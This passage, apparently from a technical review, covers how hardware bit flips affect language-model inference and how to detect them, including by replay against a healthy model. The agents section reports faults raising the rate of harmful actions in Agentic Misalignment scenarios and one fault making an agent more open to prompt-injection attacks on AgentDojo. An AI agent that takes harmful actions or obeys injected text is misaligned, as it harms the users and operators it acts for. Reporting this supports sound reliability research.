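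Huang and colleagues rank number formats, from most to least robust, as quantized integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. An integer has no exponent, so a flipped bit can cause a large error but not an astronomical one. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer, for example, moves it by 128 steps out of 256. Float32 and bfloat16 have the same number of exponent bits, so their worst flips are equally bad. Float32 probably ranks higher partly because a random flip among its 32 bits is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit as one among bfloat16's 16.

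Huang and colleagues also tested two flipped bits in the same weight. Over all thirteen tasks, Phi averaged 65.54% without faults, 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two. They call the drop from one flip to two a slight reduction, but it increased the loss from 1.6 points to 3.6. The same arithmetic may explain why the loss roughly doubled, since two random flips in the same number are twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit.

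### Mixture-of-experts models

Idle experts mask weight faults but do little to mask activation faults, which occur only in parts of the model that are running. On BoolQ, weight faults during prefill lowered the dense Phi model's score by 2.33 points and its mixture-of-experts counterpart's by 1.50, while activation faults lowered them by 1.29 and 2.06 points, respectively. In the first-token stage of the same test, activation faults lowered the mixture-of-experts model's score slightly less than the dense model's. Router errors are much more dangerous because they can send a token to the wrong expert, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

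Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, reached a different conclusion after more than 13 million injections into several models. They found mixture-of-experts models more vulnerable than dense ones on multiple-choice tests, and more reliable only on tasks with longer answers. They attribute the vulnerability to changes in which experts the router selects. Their mixture-of-experts model had 18.4 billion parameters and was based on Llama 3.2, and their weight faults flipped two bits instead of one. They graded multiple-choice answers by comparing the model's scores for the options, without generating text. Any of these differences could reverse the result, and neither study varied them one at a time.

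The two teams' findings on weight and activation faults mostly agree when compared at the same stage. Sun and colleagues found weight faults worse overall, while Huang and colleagues stress activation faults in the first-token stage. But Sun and colleagues scored options, which involves no separate first-token stage, so their result should be compared with Huang and colleagues' prefill results, where weight faults were also slightly worse on most tasks.

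### Changed output and wrong output

The damage Chai and colleagues report looks far worse than LLMFI's few points, but their "abnormal" results include crashes, which flips in activations seldom cause. In their six small models, one flipped register bit caused an abnormal result in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Most crashes came from integer instructions, which calculate memory addresses. Floating-point instructions caused 59% of the silent corruptions. They count any changed token as a silent corruption, even if the answer is still right.

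How much that inflates the harm depends on the task. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured both quantities at once with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They flipped the top mantissa bit or the sign bit of one number in the part of the KV cache that stores a shared system prompt. They then looked only at questions the model had answered correctly before the flip. The results for the mantissa bit were:

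| Task | Replies that changed | Replies that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Counted by changed replies, MMLU-Pro looks about 120 times as fragile as TriviaQA. Counted by wrong answers, it is about 12 times as fragile. A model can write the same program in many ways, so most changes to code are harmless, but a different answer to a trivia question is usually wrong. (The true share for TriviaQA is somewhat lower, 47% by the researchers' own reading, because the automatic scoring rejected some reworded but correct answers.)

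Accuracy measures only a fault's net effect, so a wrong answer that the fault happens to correct cancels out a right answer that it spoils. This is one way a faulty model can score higher than a healthy one, as Sun and colleagues saw with activation faults on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They also found that the generated text got much worse in cases where the model seemed to tolerate the faults, judging by accuracy.

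The choice of questions also affects the results. Chai and colleagues rank GSM8K among the more robust tasks, with some models still right about 60% of the time after eight flips, whereas Sun and colleagues found that faults affect tasks with more complex reasoning more. But Chai and colleagues tested single questions that each model reliably answered correctly. GPT-2 solves only about 1% of GSM8K, so a question that such a model always gets right is unlikely to represent the rest.

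### Disagreements about layers and components

Huang and colleagues found the last blocks most fragile, while Xie and colleagues found the early blocks slightly more fragile. Chai and colleagues found no common pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first layer had an error rate near 0.3, and later layers settled at much lower rates. GPT-2 Large had peaks in error rate throughout its layers, and most layers of the Qwen3 models stayed below 0.05.

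Huang's and Xie's results probably differ because of the amount of damage. Huang and colleagues flip one bit while the model processes one token, and later blocks have a fair chance of absorbing the error. Xie and colleagues inject errors at a set rate into all the matrix multiplications of a block, so every token of the prompt may leave that block damaged. The earlier the block, the more of the model receives bad input. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports a related pattern for a much cruder change, deleting whole layers or swapping neighbouring ones. The early and final layers matter most, and the middle ones matter surprisingly little.

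The total size of the errors is also a poor guide to how much harm they do. Xie and colleagues kept the sum of the errors fixed and varied their number, as if comparing one error of a million with a thousand errors of a thousand each. In robust layers, such as the one that computes keys, a few huge errors or a great many tiny ones did little harm, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors ruined the result. In the layers that feed a normalization step, even a few large errors did serious harm. Results for isolated flips therefore can't simply be scaled up to predict the effect of widespread damage.

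The ranking of components by vulnerability also changes with the method. Chai and colleagues found the head most vulnerable, with a value above 0.18 in Qwen3-0.6B, compared with roughly 0.03 to 0.06 for attention and the feed-forward part and less than 0.02 for normalization layers. Wen and colleagues found attention and the feed-forward part most sensitive, followed by the head and then the embedding.

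These rankings measure different things. Chai and colleagues measure how often the final output changed, counting only runs in which a component's output was wrong. Wen and colleagues flip a fixed share of each component's stored bits, so larger components receive more flips. In the models they analysed, the feed-forward layers typically hold over 60% of the weights. A given error is most likely to change the final output if it occurs in the head, but most errors in stored weights will be in the feed-forward layers.

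Chai's low value for normalization layers is also consistent with Xie, because an error that arises inside a normalization layer affects few numbers, whereas a huge error that enters one affects the whole vector.

### How failures change as damage grows

Wen and colleagues sorted corrupted answers into four types: fluent text with faulty reasoning, drift into another language, early stopping, and strings of meaningless tokens. When three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved competition mathematics problems, language drift and early stopping began to appear alongside faulty reasoning at intermediate error rates, and meaningless tokens became the main type at high rates. Huang and colleagues saw milder language drift after single bit flips, with DeepSeek sometimes switching from English to Chinese.

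In programming tasks the change was abrupt. Faulty logic was the main error up to a fault rate of 10⁻⁹, and above that every corrupted answer consisted of meaningless tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strict syntax of code, which explains why a damaged program fails its tests but hardly explains why the model stops producing recognizable text. The contrast between the two tasks may instead come from the models, because they used different ones for each task, and some of the programming models had only about a billion parameters.

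At the lowest error rate, most runs contain no bit flips, so some of the faulty reasoning may be mistakes that a fault-free model would also make on hard problems.

### Faults in agents

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. A corrupted output can therefore lead to a bad action, but the agent may notice the problem and try again. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits in one random weight and left them flipped for a whole run. They did 6,814 runs on 218 tasks from three benchmarks, with 8–13 clean runs and 15–25 faulty runs per task. Their main model was Qwen3.6-27B.

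Whether a model recovers depends on the kind of error. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while attackers try to mislead them, Qwen3.6-27B completed the task in 24.4% of the faulty runs with a malformed tool call. It recovered either by detecting that the intended change had not happened and repeating the call, or by checking the call against the tool's specification and correcting it. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B recovered in only 3.3% of such runs. No model recovered from a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches the output limit.

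The injected faults may not have caused every malformed call. With faults, Qwen3.8-27B made malformed calls at a rate of 61.4%, yet it completed more tasks (57.0%) than it did without them (51.0%). Rubey and colleagues give no malformed-call rate for clean runs to compare against.

Faults also raise costs by making the output longer, which task accuracy does not measure. On HomeBench, which tests commands for smart homes, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while the average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across all three benchmarks the increase was 38.0%, and runs with token storms produced 96.0% of the extra tokens. The median run grew much less. On AgentDojo, the number of turns fell by 5.1% because the benchmark ends a run when a token storm produces no usable action. A system that allowed retries might cost more to run.

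The faults that matter most for safety left the text fluent and the tool calls valid, so a check of the output's format would not catch them. In some runs the agent misread a number, changed a transaction without good reason or sent an escalation to the wrong person.

The evidence on whether faults increase harmful behaviour is mixed. In Agentic Misalignment, a set of scenarios that tempt an agent to do harm, Qwen3.6-27B's rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% without faults to 42.2% with them. For the other two models, the rate fell by one or two percentage points. Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics to separate the effect of faults from normal variation between runs.

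### Why a small average can hide severe failures

Suppose a healthy model scores 85%, and one fault in fifty reduces its score to zero while the other 49 have no effect. The average score over all faults is then 83.3%, the same as if every fault lowered the score by 1.7 points. Sun and colleagues' average loss of 2.28% alone could fit either pattern, but their worst case of 13.09% shows that the damage is uneven.

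LLMFI's main results can't distinguish the two either, because each trial draws a new random fault and tries it on one question. This reasonably models a brief disturbance, but for a corrupted weight that stays in memory, an operator needs to know how one fault affects every question.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, show that the damage from random bit flips can vary widely between trials. They flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a very small model, at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or roughly 200,000 bits per trial. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

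They then replayed flips from some of the failed trials one at a time and found single bits that could ruin the model alone. The reason lies in how a weight error enters a layer's output. If a fault changes a weight by Δw, and the activation that the weight multiplies is x, the output changes by

Δy = x · Δw

The dangerous weights all multiplied the same activation, number 706 in its layer, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Changing one of these weights therefore did at least 30 times as much damage as making the same change to a weight that multiplied most of the neighbouring activations.

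If every collapse came from a single critical bit, a failure rate of 5.2% implies only about 180 such bits among some 680 million. A researcher who flipped one random bit per trial would need nearly four million trials, on average, to hit one. The estimate applies to one small model in one format, and Liu and Chen traced only some of the collapses, but it shows why a random sample of faults can miss the worst ones.

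Rubey and colleagues found a comparable case in agent security. On average, random faults barely changed the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.6-27B in AgentDojo, from 32.7% to 32.5%. They then took one fault that had let an attack through and ran the damaged model on the whole benchmark. The attack success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% in the tasks set in Slack. The model also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks (58.0% instead of 56.0%), so a test of ordinary task performance would not have detected the fault. Because they chose this fault for having already caused a failure, the result doesn't show how common such faults are.

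An average over questions can also hide how unevenly faults affect them. Yamamoto and Matsuura asked Qwen3-8B each question 16 times without any fault, using sampling, and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. On TriviaQA, 11% of the questions were fragile. When they flipped two different bits in each of 30 places in the cache, correct answers became wrong only on these fragile questions.

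## Faults hidden by earlier errors in the generated text

Injection experiments usually put one fault into each run, but a defective GPU can corrupt several steps of the same reply. Once one fault has changed a token, the next may occur in text that no longer resembles the fault-free reply. A tester who compares the two replies can't tell how many faults caused the mismatches.

No published experiment appears to put two faults at different steps of one reply and count how often the first hides the second. Huang and colleagues inject one fault per trial. Altenbernd and colleagues flip bits in up to 256 activations per trial, but all of them lie in one 64-by-64 patch of a single layer's output. The case for this kind of masking therefore rests on how decoding works and on experiments with related changes such as quantization.

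### Three ways a reply can hide a fault

**The scores change but the token doesn't.** Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often a shift in scores changes the top token. The study compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models with the originals. The alterations were mostly forms of compression, plus some random weight noise, and none were bit flips. Both models read the same text, and Felicio computed the total variation between their next-token probabilities at each position:

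TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to token i. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

In the "So long and thanks for" example, raising the logit of "the" by 0.2 produces a total variation of about 0.045. By Felicio's ratio, an alteration with this average effect would change about one token in twenty. A bit flip may not follow this ratio, because compression introduces small errors throughout the model, while a flip starts with a single wrong number.

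Once a wrong token makes the faulty run's reply differ from the reference run's, any later fault acts on text that the reference run never processed, so there is no correct value to compare with the faulty one.

**The fault-free model was already wrong.** If a model fails a question without a fault, a fault can't lower its right-or-wrong score on that question. In Huang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek LLM 7B solved 13.07% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH500. A fault could have ruined its replies to the other 87% without lowering the score.

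Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found a similar problem in model editing, which alters a few weights to change one fact and should leave other answers unchanged. Before any edit, Llama 3 8B's answers matched the official ones on only about 33% of 2,000 questions that researchers use to check for side effects. They recommend comparing the edited model's behaviour with its behaviour before the edit instead of with official answers, and the same approach suits fault testing.

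Comparing the tested model's token scores with a healthy model's reveals a fault even if the chosen token stays the same. Testers can also compare the two models' replies, even when the healthy model's reply is wrong. Neither comparison helps once a fault has changed an earlier token, because the two models are then continuing different text.

### Two transient faults in one reply

Suppose a model answers "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" with greedy decoding, and treat each word as one token. Fault A corrupts an activation at step 2 and fault B corrupts one at step 5. Both are transient. The replies might look like this:

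| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | It | is | in | central | Paris | . |
| Fault A only | It | stands | near | the | Seine | . |
| Faults A and B | It | stands | near | the | river | . |

A tester who has only the first and last rows sees mismatches at steps 2 to 5. The middle row shows that fault A alone would cause mismatches at all four steps, so the mismatch at step 5 is not evidence of fault B. The match at step 6 also means little, because both sentences end there.

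In a simulation, a researcher can produce the middle row by leaving out fault B, and then detect that fault from the difference between "Seine" and "river". Nobody can do this on a real defective machine, because there is no way to switch off one fault and keep the other.

Forced replay removes the difference in text. After each step, the tester discards the model's choice and supplies the reference token instead.

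| Text supplied | Healthy model's next token | Faulty model's next token |
|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | It | It |
| It | is | **stands** |
| It is | in | in |
| It is in | central | central |
| It is in central | Paris | **London** |
| It is in central Paris | . | . |

The mismatch at step 5 now stands out, and a difference in the text can't have caused it. Fault B also looks more serious than before, because it puts the tower in the wrong country in the reference text, whereas in the free reply it replaced "Seine" with the harmless "river".

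Because both faults are transient, the injector has to recreate them at the same steps of the replay. If they had occurred naturally, replaying the text on the same machine a day later would not reveal them.

A replay in the opposite direction can still find these faults. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking companies that serve models to customers, feeds the suspect system's reply through a trusted copy of the model. It compares each token in the reply with the one the trusted copy would have produced at that position. In the example, the reply is "It stands near the river." The trusted copy would have produced "is" instead of "stands" and "Seine" instead of "river", and the same tokens everywhere else. The comparison shows the effects of both faults, even though neither fault is still present.

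The trusted copy can also do this kind of replay quickly, because all the tokens are known in advance and can be processed in one prefill pass. Prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding. However, the tester must allow for harmless numerical differences between the two systems.

### What the cache keeps after the token is restored

Restoring the token doesn't repair the KV cache. At step 2, the model processes "It", the token it produced at step 1, and stores a key and a value for it in every block. Suppose fault A corrupts the output of block 10 in a model with 32 blocks. The error carries into the later blocks, so blocks 11 to 32 store wrong keys and values for "It". The tester then replaces "stands" with "is", but the entries for "It" stay wrong, and attention reads them again at step 5. If one stored value is off by 2.0 and attention gives "It" a weight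 of 0.1, the attention output is off by 0.2.

"London" may therefore come from fault B, the values that fault A left in the cache, or both together. To find out which, the tester discards the cache, rebuilds it without faults from the prompt and "It is in", and injects fault B while the model processes "central". If the model still outputs "London", fault B alone is enough. If it outputs "Paris", the values left by fault A contributed, and a replay with only fault A shows whether they were enough.

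A fault in the head or in the last block's feed-forward part does not corrupt the cache, because the model has already stored every key and value for that token. Restoring the correct token is therefore enough to stop the error from carrying over to later tokens. These faults include those in the last block's down_proj layer, which was the most fragile layer in Huang and colleagues' tests.

An activation fault that leaves the current token unchanged can still affect later decoding, although these late faults do not. Huang and colleagues write that decoding proceeds normally after such a fault, but they note elsewhere that corrupted activations reach the cache, and Altenbernd and colleagues saw fewer changed outputs when they turned caching off.

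### What a cache reset has to remove

Damage in a cache doesn't fade by itself. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped one bit in the cached values of a system prompt, which the serving program vLLM stores once and shares among all requests that begin with it. They followed the next 100 requests in each of 240 trials, using two eight-billion-parameter models, and found that the number of changed replies grew linearly. In a separate experiment, requests with a different system prompt were unaffected.

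Such an entry can stay in use for a long time. In their later paper, Yamamoto and Matsuura cite traffic records from one large provider in which system-prompt blocks remained in use for up to 20 hours.

Sending the same prompt again reuses the damaged block, because vLLM finds cached blocks by a hash of their tokens and doesn't check the stored numbers. To avoid this, the operator can clear the cache or give the request a new "cache salt", an extra value that vLLM includes in the hash. A new salt makes the lookup fail, so vLLM recomputes the block.

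Recomputing only part of the cache can do more harm than reusing all of it. Yamamoto and Matsuura compared requests that reused a cached copy of the user's question with requests that recomputed the question after the bit flip. The recomputation read the damaged system prompt and spread the error into the question's entries. This raised the share of changed replies on MMLU-Pro from 60% to 64%, and the share of correct answers that became wrong on TriviaQA from 0.16% to 0.31%.

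Huang and colleagues propose generating the first output token twice from the same cache and rejecting the reply if the two tokens differ. This check caught 82.2% of the activation faults that lowered accuracy. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache during prefill, so both attempts read the same wrong values and could produce the same wrong token.

### If the first fault is a corrupted weight

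Now suppose fault A flips a bit in a weight at step 2 and the weight stays wrong. The free replies could look the same as before, but the replay becomes harder to interpret. The model also uses the bad weight in steps 3 to 6, so the weight alone could cause "London" at step 5, even if the cache is clean.

Rebuilding the cache on the faulty machine corrupts the prompt's entries as well. Those entries were correct in the original run because the model processed the prompt before the bit flipped, but a rebuild runs the prompt through the bad weight. A clean cache has to come from a healthy copy of the model, or from the same machine after someone has reloaded the weights.

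To isolate fault B in a simulation, the researcher runs two replays that both contain the bad weight and adds fault B to only one of them. The replay with only the bad weight serves as the reference, so any difference that appears at step 5 comes from fault B. Fault B might have a different effect in a healthy model, because two faults can reinforce or cancel each other.

Operators seldom need to separate them this way. If the arithmetic is reproducible, a corrupted weight produces the same mismatches on every replay, whereas a transient fault disappears. If reloading the weights removes the mismatches, the stored copy was corrupted. An intermittent defect is harder to identify because it may not recur on the second replay.

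The changed context does little to hinder detection of a persistent fault, because a single mismatch is enough to make the machine suspect. The changed context matters when the tester wants to know how many faults there are, where they occurred, or how many positions one fault affects.

### The first point of divergence

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, give a definition that works for any two greedy replies y and y′ to the same prompt:

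d = min { t : yₜ ≠ y′ₜ }

The number d is the first step at which the tokens differ. It is infinite if the replies are identical. In the Eiffel Tower example, d = 2. *Divergent Token Metrics*, a 2023 paper on compressed models, had already proposed a first-divergent-token measure.

Before step d, both models produced the same tokens, but a fault may still have shifted the scores or left wrong values in the cache. At step d, the two models still have the same input text, so the difference must come from the computation at that step, a wrong weight, or wrong values in the cache. After step d, the input texts differ, which can cause a mismatch even without a further fault. A later match doesn't show that the hardware has recovered.

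Longer replies are less likely to stay identical. *ROTE* (2026), a paper on how well neural networks memorize sequences, uses a basic rule of probability that applies here too. If εⱼ is the chance that step j differs, given that all earlier steps matched, then

P(first k tokens identical) = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_k)

If each token had a 1% chance of changing, 90% of ten-token replies would stay identical, but only 37% of 100-token replies and 5% of 300-token replies would. One percent is a strict standard. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, call a quantized model practically indistinguishable from the original if the two would pick the same token 99% of the time when their random draws are matched as favourably as possible.

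Replies can also diverge early on healthy hardware. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks using three types of NVIDIA GPU. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, replies that differed between GPUs first did so after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. Reasoning replies can run to thousands of tokens, so most of a reply may come after the first divergence even if the hardware has no fault.

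Counting every mismatch in the reply is a poor way to count errors, because one inserted word can shift all the later words by one position and make nearly all of them differ. In their first paper, Yamamoto and Matsuura report the share of differing positions as a measure of how deeply a flip affects a reply. This is a reasonable use, but the share does not measure how many separate mistakes the model made.

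### What happens at different decode steps

Huang and colleagues first injected faults at a random decode step and found small effects. On GSM8K, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 83.03% to 82.91% with activation faults and to 82.54% with weight faults. They warn that averaging over random steps can be misleading. On HumanEval, the model could produce up to 512 tokens, but many programs are much shorter, so some faults may have occurred at steps that no longer affected the answer.

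They then tested Phi on GSM8K and HumanEval with faults at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Weight faults did slightly more harm than activation faults, and the model recovered less often from faults in the early steps. They attribute the lower recovery to early tokens setting up the problem or the line of reasoning, which later tokens refine. But an early fault can also affect more of the remaining text, and a weight that goes wrong at step 2 damages more steps than one that goes wrong at step 64. Final-answer accuracy can't separate these effects.

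For a single GSM8K question, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from step 4 to step 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them, and other questions showed the same pattern. They suspect that the sensitive steps are those where the model writes a number it needs for the calculation, rather than a word like "the". A test that injects faults at only a few steps could easily miss the sensitive ones.

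They also flipped bits directly in the KV cache and measured accuracy on ARC:

| Fault | Accuracy lost, Phi | Accuracy lost, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in a weight during prefill | 1.38 points | 1.29 points |
| Bit flip in the KV cache | 0.78 points | 0.23 points |

They conclude that the cache tolerates memory faults better than the weights do. The small differences deserve some caution, because faults in the keys or values alone lowered Phi's accuracy more than faults in the cache as a whole. Accuracy fell from a fault-free 85.20% to 84.16% for keys and 84.28% for values, a loss of about one point each, compared with 0.78 points for the whole cache.

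The damage also varied between neighbouring layers. Accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8 of Phi's cache and 73.33% with faults in layer 9. If faults struck all 32 layers equally often, layer 9 alone would lower the average by 0.37 points, nearly half of the total loss. Huang and colleagues suggest that some layers store more important context than others, but do not establish the cause.

ARC is a lenient test for a damaged cache because only the first output token counts. Huang and colleagues report similar trends on tasks with longer answers, but they score only the final result.

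### Choosing a test that avoids the problem

Earlier errors can't hide a fault in a one-token test, because there is no earlier output. These tests take little compute, and a corrupted weight has many chances to affect the output because it is used across the whole prompt. The test is more sensitive when the prompt's top two next tokens have nearly equal scores. However, a one-token test never enters the decode stage, so it can't trigger a fault in a GPU program that runs only during decoding.

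**Short outputs** are a compromise. Twenty ten-token replies cover as many steps as one 200-token reply, but each starts without errors from the previous replies in its text. If one diverges halfway, the tester loses five tokens of usable comparison instead of 100. The replies should not share a cached prefix, because one damaged block could affect all twenty. Short outputs can't show failures that take time to develop, such as the token storms that Rubey and colleagues saw in agents.

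**Injecting a fault at each step in turn** shows the effect of a single fault most clearly, but testing 100 faults at each step of a 200-token reply takes 20,000 trials. Saving a clean copy of the cache at every step greatly reduces the computation, because each trial can start just before its fault and needs only one pass through the model to show whether the next token changes. To learn whether the final answer also changes, the tester has to generate the rest of the reply. Since each trial contains only one fault, this method can't show how two faults interact.

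Forced replay with a clean cache can handle long replies and several faults, and it shows every position where the model would have produced a different token. Its weakness is that the model being tested does not generate the text itself.

### The objection that forced replay uses the wrong contexts

When a faulty model generates text freely, it may produce text that the healthy model never would, and it may fail only when continuing from that text. Replaying the healthy model's text can miss such a failure because the faulty model then predicts each token from the healthy model's text instead of its own.

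In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantized three small Qwen3 models to below three bits per weight. They then trained them to match the original models' predictions on fixed texts, a use of forced replay for training. Averaged over the models and two compression levels, the repaired models kept 86% of the original score on short questions that required no text generation, 56% on GSM8K, and 27% on MATH-500, where solutions are longer.

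The contrast is weaker than it looks. Before the repair, the quantized models scored zero on every task that required writing but kept 56–76% of their original score on the short questions, presumably because guessing earns points there. Measured from that floor, the repaired models recovered about 60% of the lost score on the short questions, close to the figure for GSM8K. MATH-500 is also harder than GSM8K, so length may not explain all of the remaining gap.

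The way these models failed is stronger evidence. On 200 MATH-500 problems, the repaired Qwen3-0.6B hit the length limit in 95% of its replies, against 27% for the original, and ended 70% in repeated phrases, against 12%. The two models stopped at similar rates for the first few dozen tokens, and the rates differed only after that. Chen and colleagues then trained the repaired model on its own replies, using the original as a guide and rewarding correct answers, and repetition fell to 17%.

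Milder damage may not build up in this way. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that language models of that time partly recovered when researchers distorted the text they were continuing. The loss in quality was limited and did not grow with the length of the distorted text. But *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that mistakes did more harm as a translation went on. Supplying the correct earlier words to an English–Chinese model raised its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, by 1.77 points in the first half it generated and 2.82 points in the second. This is perhaps the closest measured counterpart to masking by earlier errors, although the models had no weight or activation faults.

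When a test supplies the correct preceding words, they can give away the next one. Liu and colleagues point out that after "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. On questions where Llama 3 8B's own answer disagreed with the official one, it still predicted 37.6% of the official answer's tokens correctly when given the preceding ones. A fault that stops a model from recalling where someone works might therefore show up only at the first word of the employer's name.

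Using both free generation and replay answers the objection. Free generation shows how the fault affects users in the contexts that the faulty model reaches by itself. Replaying the healthy model's text through the faulty model shows where the fault changes the next token when the preceding text is the same. Replaying the faulty model's text through a healthy model, as Karvonen and colleagues do, covers the contexts that the first replay misses.

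Even the two replays together can understate a failure. A healthy model given text that repeats a phrase twenty times may well predict the phrase again. The replay would then flag only the few tokens where the repetition began and not the hundreds that followed, even though the user received a reply with no answer.

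## Telling a fault from ordinary variation between runs

Comparing a machine's output with a healthy machine's reveals a fault only if two healthy machines would have produced the same output, and often they don't. Sampling causes differences because it picks tokens at random, but outputs can also differ under greedy decoding. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

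### Why healthy runs disagree

One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions, as 256 + 1 + 1 did in bfloat16. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in the same format with much smaller numbers:

| Order | After the first addition | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 | about 0.0043 | 1.0078125 |
| (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

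Just above 1, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078125 apart. Each small number is less than half that gap, but their sum is more than half. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result here, but order still matters for other numbers, such as 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. It doesn't change at random. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself, but with a small one, the program may split a sum among several cores to keep them busy and then add the partial results. A reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that the order can change in the same way in attention, in normalization and when several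 GPUs combine their results.

Using a different type of GPU changes more than the order of operations, because software libraries choose different kernels for each type and the tensor cores of different generations round differently. Cooper and colleagues compared greedy replies across three GPU types and found that 31% to 100% of them, depending on the model and benchmark, differed between at least two types. On a single GPU, up to 25% of pairs of runs differed because the batches differed. The prompt can also change unnoticed. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight produced differences in up to 37.6% of comparisons that would otherwise have matched.

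Whether a rounding difference changes a token depends on the gap g between the top two logits. If the gap differs by Δ between two GPUs, the token changes only when Δ is larger than g and has the right sign. Cooper and colleagues estimate the chance of a change at one token as

p = ½ · P(g < |Δ|)

In bfloat16, the median shift was 0.063. For small x, the probability that the gap g was below x was roughly 0.06x to 0.17x, depending on the model. Using 0.1x gives a per-token chance of change of p ≈ 0.003, so a 300-token reply has about a 61% chance of changing on healthy hardware. These estimates were typically about 50% higher than the measured rate of changed replies, which is good for such a simple model.

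These differences can change benchmark scores more than a fault does. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with greedy decoding in 12 setups that varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The random bit flips in Huang and colleagues' experiments lowered average scores by about five points at most, though those experiments used other models and tasks. If a tester compares a suspect machine's score with one from a different setup, the gap may come from the setup rather than a fault.

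### False alarms and misses

Karvonen and colleagues treat the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the system ran as specified and any difference is harmless numerical noise, and the alternative is that something is wrong. The tester computes a number S that measures the difference and raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold. The tester sets this threshold beforehand by measuring S on trusted machines.

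A false alarm is an alarm on a healthy system, and a miss is a fault that raises no alarm. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a given fault, which is one minus the probability of a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also reduces power.

The more machines an operator tests, the more false alarms there are. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 healthy machines is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At the same rate, an operator who tests 10,000 GPUs every day would get about 100 false alarms a day. Based on the rate of silent corruption that ByteDance measured in training, a cluster of that size has a real incident about every eight days. The operator would therefore get about 800 false alarms for each real incident, even if the test caught every fault.

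The operator can keep the chance of any false alarm in a daily round below 5% by setting the false-alarm rate per machine to 5% divided by the number of tests, or 0.000005. Alternatively, the operator can retest every machine that raises an alarm. If the two tests are independent, only one healthy machine in 10,000 fails both. But a healthy GPU that uses a different kernel from the reference will probably fail both tests, and an intermittent fault may not recur in the second.

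### Exact match

If healthy runs always agree exactly, any difference is evidence of a change, and there is no ordinary variation to allow for. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this on one type of GPU with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. However, generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens with Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on this work.

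An operator who only wants to test a machine may not need special kernels. Thinking Machines Lab points out that an ordinary server gives the same output if it receives exactly the same set of requests. The operator can take the machine out of service, send it a fixed batch of test prompts, and compare the results to those from a healthy machine with the same hardware and software.

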